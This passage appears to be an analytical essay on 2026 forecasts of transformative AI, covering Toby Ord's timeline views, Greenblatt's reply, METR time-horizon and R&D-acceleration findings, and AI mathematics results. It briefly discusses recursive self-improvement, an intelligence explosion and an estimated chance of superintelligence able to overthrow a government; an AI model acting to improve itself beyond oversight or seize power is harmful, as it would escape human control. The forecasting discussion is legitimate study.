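Eight months later the experts still disagreed, but over earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes abruptly changing his mind. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

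Two weeks later Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself into superintelligence within three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, five years earlier than the date Ord had quoted. Patel had titled the opening of a 2025 interview with Erdil and a colleague "AGI will take another 3 decades". The view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was close to Kokotajlo's. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary in which Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

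Ord's claim of lasting disagreement therefore holds up. Patel's two guests agreed on more than he had expected, but their dates still differed by about a decade. Ord's position among the forecasters has changed, though. In March his median was well between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, but by November it was only two years earlier than that of Erdil, the sceptic in the debate. Ord and Erdil also give similar near-term odds, since Ord's March figures imply roughly a 13% chance by late 2029.

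The forecasters also tend to change their views together. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before, but opinion swung back before he published it. If the whole group can move by several years in a few months, the spread of its forecasts on any one day understates how wrong it might be, which is a reason to extend the range beyond those forecasts at both ends.

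### Planning without a date

Ord is mainly interested in how people should act given such a wide range. He warns officials against treating it as permission to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't ignore the risk because of the 80% chance that it won't. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he extended the example to a town where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, when there would be no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later. It shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the eruption has begun.

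The world would be least prepared for transformative AI if it arrived early, so Ord recommends giving that possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments give it far too little. He also worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and be betting on one, but he calls the governments' neglect the bigger mistake.

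One way their bet could fail is that plans that suit today's world may not suit a later one. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Mass unemployment might make strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that people should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and that they should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

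The other danger is that they will drop valuable projects because these take too long. Ord's example is a book, with its five-year wait for results. With a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general, if a slow project would achieve m times as much as a quick one, and p is the chance that it comes too late, its expected value is

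m × (1 − p)

compared with 1 for the quick project. A project with ten times the impact and a 20% chance of coming too late is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8. Even at a 50% chance it is worth 5. When p is 20%, the slow project wins if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much.

Much depends on how often people have a tenfold option. Ord cites Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. He also cites AI governance, a field he hadn't heard of ten years ago. Both are successes picked with hindsight, and most new organisations don't grow like that. Ord himself guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best only about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

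### Greenblatt's case for the near term

In the most popular reply on several forums, Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that work on early scenarios does more good if the scenario comes true, because fewer people are working on them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that still looks like this one. Finally, he expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if AI arrives early.

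Ord's sum leaves leverage out. Suppose the quick project is worth 1 if transformative AI comes late and L if it comes early, while the slow project is worth m if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. The quick project is then the better choice when

L > (m − 1) × (1 − p) / p

If a slow project would have ten times the impact, L must be more than 36 when p is 20%, Ord's figure, and more than 9 when p is 50%, Greenblatt's figure for automated AI research. If the slow project would have only twice the impact, the thresholds fall to 4 and 1. Greenblatt's advice is therefore right for people whose slower options are only slightly better, but much harder to defend for people with an exceptional slow option.

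The size of L remains an open question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, had already questioned whether early scenarios offer more leverage at all. Another commenter doubted Greenblatt's claim that focusing on short timelines does little harm if AI comes late, noting that AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

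When Wiblin read him Greenblatt's comment in July, Ord called its author "characteristically correct" and said he himself had perhaps concentrated too much on the risk of finishing too late. His own timelines were only "a bit longer". But he didn't accept that Greenblatt's points apply to everyone. He said that someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post on AI policy by 2035 should probably keep going, and that it would be a mistake to ask the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to drop a credible long-term research plan for something quicker. A theorist working on AI safety might have more reason to follow Greenblatt, since long-range theory can easily drift in an unproductive direction.

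By then Greenblatt and Ord agreed about most of the considerations but differed over how many people have a long-term option good enough to outweigh them. Greenblatt thought most people should focus on the near term, and Ord wanted a portfolio in which different people prepare for different dates. Neither estimated what share of people should do which.

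## The case for a longer wait, and the evidence of late 2026

Ord gave his fullest reasons for thinking a long wait is quite possible in the 80,000 Hours interview of July 2, 2026, which came out in August. When Rob Wiblin asked him why AGI could take until 2040 or later, Ord mentioned a possible moratorium but talked mostly about the technology. By early December there was new evidence on most of his reasons, and much of it pointed to faster progress.

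### How far there is to go

AI researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Models at first solve a few percent of a benchmark. Once they solve nearly all of it, researchers move on to a harder one. Image recognition benchmarks went from handwritten digits to photographs of everyday objects and then to harder images. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, models went from a couple of percent in late 2024 to nearly full marks by the end of 2025. Ord says that people can often predict when models will master the current benchmark, but not how many more will follow. He used to feel there was about one left before AGI, and now thinks there could be ten.

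He has the same worry about METR's time horizons. Some people expected that an AI able to do an eight-hour task could do a job by repeating this every day. Then they thought it might need to handle forty-hour tasks. Ord is willing to assume that the trend continues indefinitely, but nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI, so the trend doesn't give a date.

METR's update of November 20 supports Ord on one point, that models could pass the eight-hour mark without AI becoming transformative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

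However, the faster the horizon doubles, the less the arrival date depends on how long a horizon transformative AI requires. The table shows when the horizon would reach various lengths if it doubled at a steady rate from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Possible threshold | Hours of work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week | 40 | early 2027 | early 2027 |
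| A working month | 167 | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| A working year | 2,000 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |

If one person thinks AGI needs a one-month horizon and another thinks it needs a career-long one, their thresholds differ by a factor of almost 500, but at the current pace their predicted dates differ by less than three years. Ord's argument therefore leaves less room for a long wait than it did when horizons doubled every seven months.

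Errors in the horizons matter little for the same reason. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or only about four months of growth. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

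The dates in the table depend on the trend continuing for years and on it also holding for work other than the mostly software tasks that METR measures. Ord especially doubts the second assumption.

### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

Recent gains have been largest in tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming. Ord contrasts these with running a café, which eventually produces a clear result, but a model that learned this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. He says there is "not that much of a theory" of how AI will become superhuman at work like this.

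Ord discussed two ways around the problem. Models carry over some habits from mathematics, such as stopping to check a step, but he wasn't sure much else transfers. Companies also use one language model to grade another's answers. This teaches a model to avoid mistakes the grader can identify, but Ord suspected it may also teach the model to be vague. Wiblin suggested a third way, paying people to grade the work, and said he had seen estimates that this might only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed that AI could arrive soon by routes like these.

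METR's November tests included some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, so the first result is good evidence for Ord's view. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary.

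OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest how long the lag might be. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

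A model with METR's 27-hour horizon should do much better than that. On Ord's half-life model it would complete 93% of three-hour tasks, and on Hamilton's correction about 83%. OpenAI's agents performed as if their horizon were around three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. The comparison is loose because the models differ and OpenAI's staff know their own systems, so a task that takes them three hours might take one of METR's testers much longer. Still, it suggests that scores on tidy tasks overstate what agents can do in a working laboratory. But if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a ninefold gap amounts to less than a year of progress.

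### Compute, data and experience

Wiblin said he could believe in a wait until 2035, but found 2040 or 2045 hard to accept when companies might have 10,000 times as much compute by then. Ord didn't share this doubt. Companies have increased compute quickly partly because they persuaded investors to pay for it, and partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips, has switched capacity from phones to AI. The share of TSMC's capacity used for AI can't go above 100%, and TSMC can't quickly expand tenfold. Ord therefore expects growth in compute to slow around 2030. Models have also learned from nearly all the books and scientific papers ever written, and another year's publications add little.

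Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, this will suggest that AI needs something else, perhaps new research ideas. This prediction is about the 2030s, so it can't be tested with evidence from 2026.

He also thinks that a very intelligent system might still lack work experience. He took the idea from an essay by Tom Reed, another 80,000 Hours host, who argued that AI can't become superintelligent inside a data centre because many skills require practice in the real world. Ord separates intelligence from capability. The system might be like the brightest graduate anyone has ever met, better than any other applicant for an entry-level job in journalism, law or finance, but not ready to run Apple. A chief executive needs to know the company's culture, have earned people's trust and have lived through a business cycle. Ord guesses that the need for experience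 could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Thousands of copies of an AI could pool what they learn, which would help with difficult clients and other cases that are rare in any one office. Pooling wouldn't help with events that happen once a decade, because all the copies would have been running for the same few years. Wiblin thought companies might record how professionals work and train models on the recordings. Ord replied that Meta had recently tried this with its own staff, who hated it, and had abandoned the attempt after the data leaked.

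This delay matters more for the wider economy than for Ord's own forecast. It may be shortest in AI research, because AI gains experience of that work by doing it inside the companies that build it. An AI might also be able to take over the world without being able to run Apple well. Ord's other condition for transformative AI, a doubling of scientific and technological progress, would take longer to meet if the system first had to learn how laboratories and factories work.

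### Why self-improvement might not take off

Many of the earliest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement. When asked whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, Ord said "No", then called such an explosion unlikely but credible.

The idea has changed over time. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the term "intelligence explosion", imagined a machine that was already better than the whole research community and could therefore build an even better machine. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a weaker program might be enough if it was good at rewriting its own code. Companies now describe a more gradual process, in which thousands of people and AI systems work together and the AI does a growing share of the work.

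Ord's main doubt is that programming may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and how to change the basic design of the models, and in July he saw little evidence that AI could do this. He said that even instantaneous programming might not change timelines "all that much". If AI removes a fraction f of the work that research requires and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

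1 / (1 − f)

Removing half the work only doubles the pace, and a tenfold speedup requires removing 90% of it. Ord adds that some of the remaining work is hard for AI to speed up. For example, scientists often have their best ideas on a walk or after a night's sleep.

If AI could replace researchers completely, Ord would consider an explosion "quite plausible". Even then, progress might slow as the systems became more complicated, or it might accelerate and soon reach a ceiling. He mentioned a guess by his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies these feedback loops, that five years of progress might happen in one year before progress levelled off. Ord pointed out the result would depend on where those five years started. The five years before the interview began before ChatGPT and ended with a technology that people can still more or less manage.

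The timing depends a lot on whether AI research still needs ideas as original as connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple connected units instead of logical rules. Ord thinks the whole field might produce an idea like that about once a decade. But researchers may already have all the big ideas they need, and small improvements may be enough from here. AI might then take over the research quickly, which is why Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo gave that a 10% chance. Ord couldn't even rule out that it had already happened in secret, though he thought this unlikely. His March forecast implies a 2% or 3% chance for any nine months before 2029, if the probability is spread evenly over the time until then.

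### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave direct evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

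The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

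Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also depends on models the company hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, without a lasting change in the pace of progress.

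METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under the formula above, AI could achieve this by removing about 41% of the work. A large enough saving on programming and routine experiments could do that, so METR's result doesn't show that AI can make the strategic decisions and design changes that Ord described.

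It does make his remark about instantaneous programming look too dismissive. If a company can almost double its pace before AI does the hardest parts of research, automating the easier parts matters a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This also weakens the argument from compute, because slower growth in compute need not mean slower progress if AI makes research more productive.

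The AI Futures Project had expected much less. It estimated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario, and every forecaster in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

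Davidson's response is especially relevant because Ord had relied on Davidson's guess in July. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion. These are separate questions because AI might fully automate research soon without progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. He splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. An explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra compute.

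Davidson found the first step much stronger than he had before, but changed his mind less about the second. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute for experiments, which is evidence against the severe, immediate bottleneck that some economists had expected. But in the first version of the post, Davidson wrote that the most plausible bottlenecks were always those that would appear later, and he still considered an explosion "far from inevitable". He also wrote in that version that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised. Six days later he changed this to say that AI was speeding up research more than he had realised, and noted that better coding might be the cause, so the question Ord considers most important remains open.

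One detail fits Ord's remark about secret progress, though on a much smaller scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, less than two weeks after Ord gave the interview, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Mathematics after the unit-distance result

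In July, Wiblin asked Ord about an OpenAI model's recent result on the unit-distance problem, which is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid, but the model found one that does. Ord was impressed, particularly because the model had used ideas from an apparently unrelated area of mathematics. But he noted that few people had tried to disprove the conjecture, since most thought it was true, and that someone who knew both areas might have found the answer.

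Ord then imagined a machine that could prove or disprove any statement in a microsecond. If it worked through every possible statement, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit-distance conjecture, so somebody would still have to choose the interesting questions. He ranked inventing new theories higher still, and gave the example of Claude Shannon, whose information theory let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. He said that AI hadn't shown it could do this "at all".

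Within five months AI had gone far beyond the unit-distance result. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic described its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also found with AI and appeared that month.

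Ord's reservations about the unit-distance result don't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of mathematicians tried to prove it, so neglect can't explain why it stayed open for so long. These results are much stronger evidence that AI can solve hard problems than anything available to Ord in July.

They still don't meet the test he set. People posed all three questions and decided decades ago that they were important. A proof can contain ideas that grow into a new theory, but proving an old conjecture doesn't by itself show that AI can create a field like Shannon's. Ord had already said that AI might soon prove theorems that would take people years, and that choosing questions and inventing fields might then be the next benchmarks, which might take only another year.

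AI research may not depend on passing his test. Mathematicians have to find questions worth asking, but AI companies already know many of theirs, such as how to train a model with less compute. The 3-SAT result was a new algorithm for a known problem, which is closer to this kind of research than founding a new branch of mathematics is. If solving such problems is enough to keep AI improving, it could become transformative before it does anything like Shannon's work. But if AI needs another idea as original as connectionism, Ord's test is the right one, and the autumn proofs provide little evidence about whether AI can pass it.

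### Whether 2038 still stands

Ord is not known to have revised his median since July. Wiblin's summary, posted on August 6, repeats the 2038 figure, which Ord gave before METR's reports and the autumn proofs.

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how far the date might move. In November 2026 Ord's median was a little over 11 years away. If that represents 11 years of progress at the old pace, and the whole field now moves twice as fast but never accelerates again, the median moves to mid-2032. If the field moves at 1.4 times the old pace, which is METR's figure with all developers included, the median is roughly the start of 2035. At three times the old pace, it is 2030.

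These dates are probably too early as corrections to Ord's forecast, because his curve already included some chance that AI would speed up research. In addition, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while transformative AI requires a doubling of science and technology as a whole. But the calculation assumes that the speedup stops growing, and METR found no clear reason for it to stop growing within the next year.
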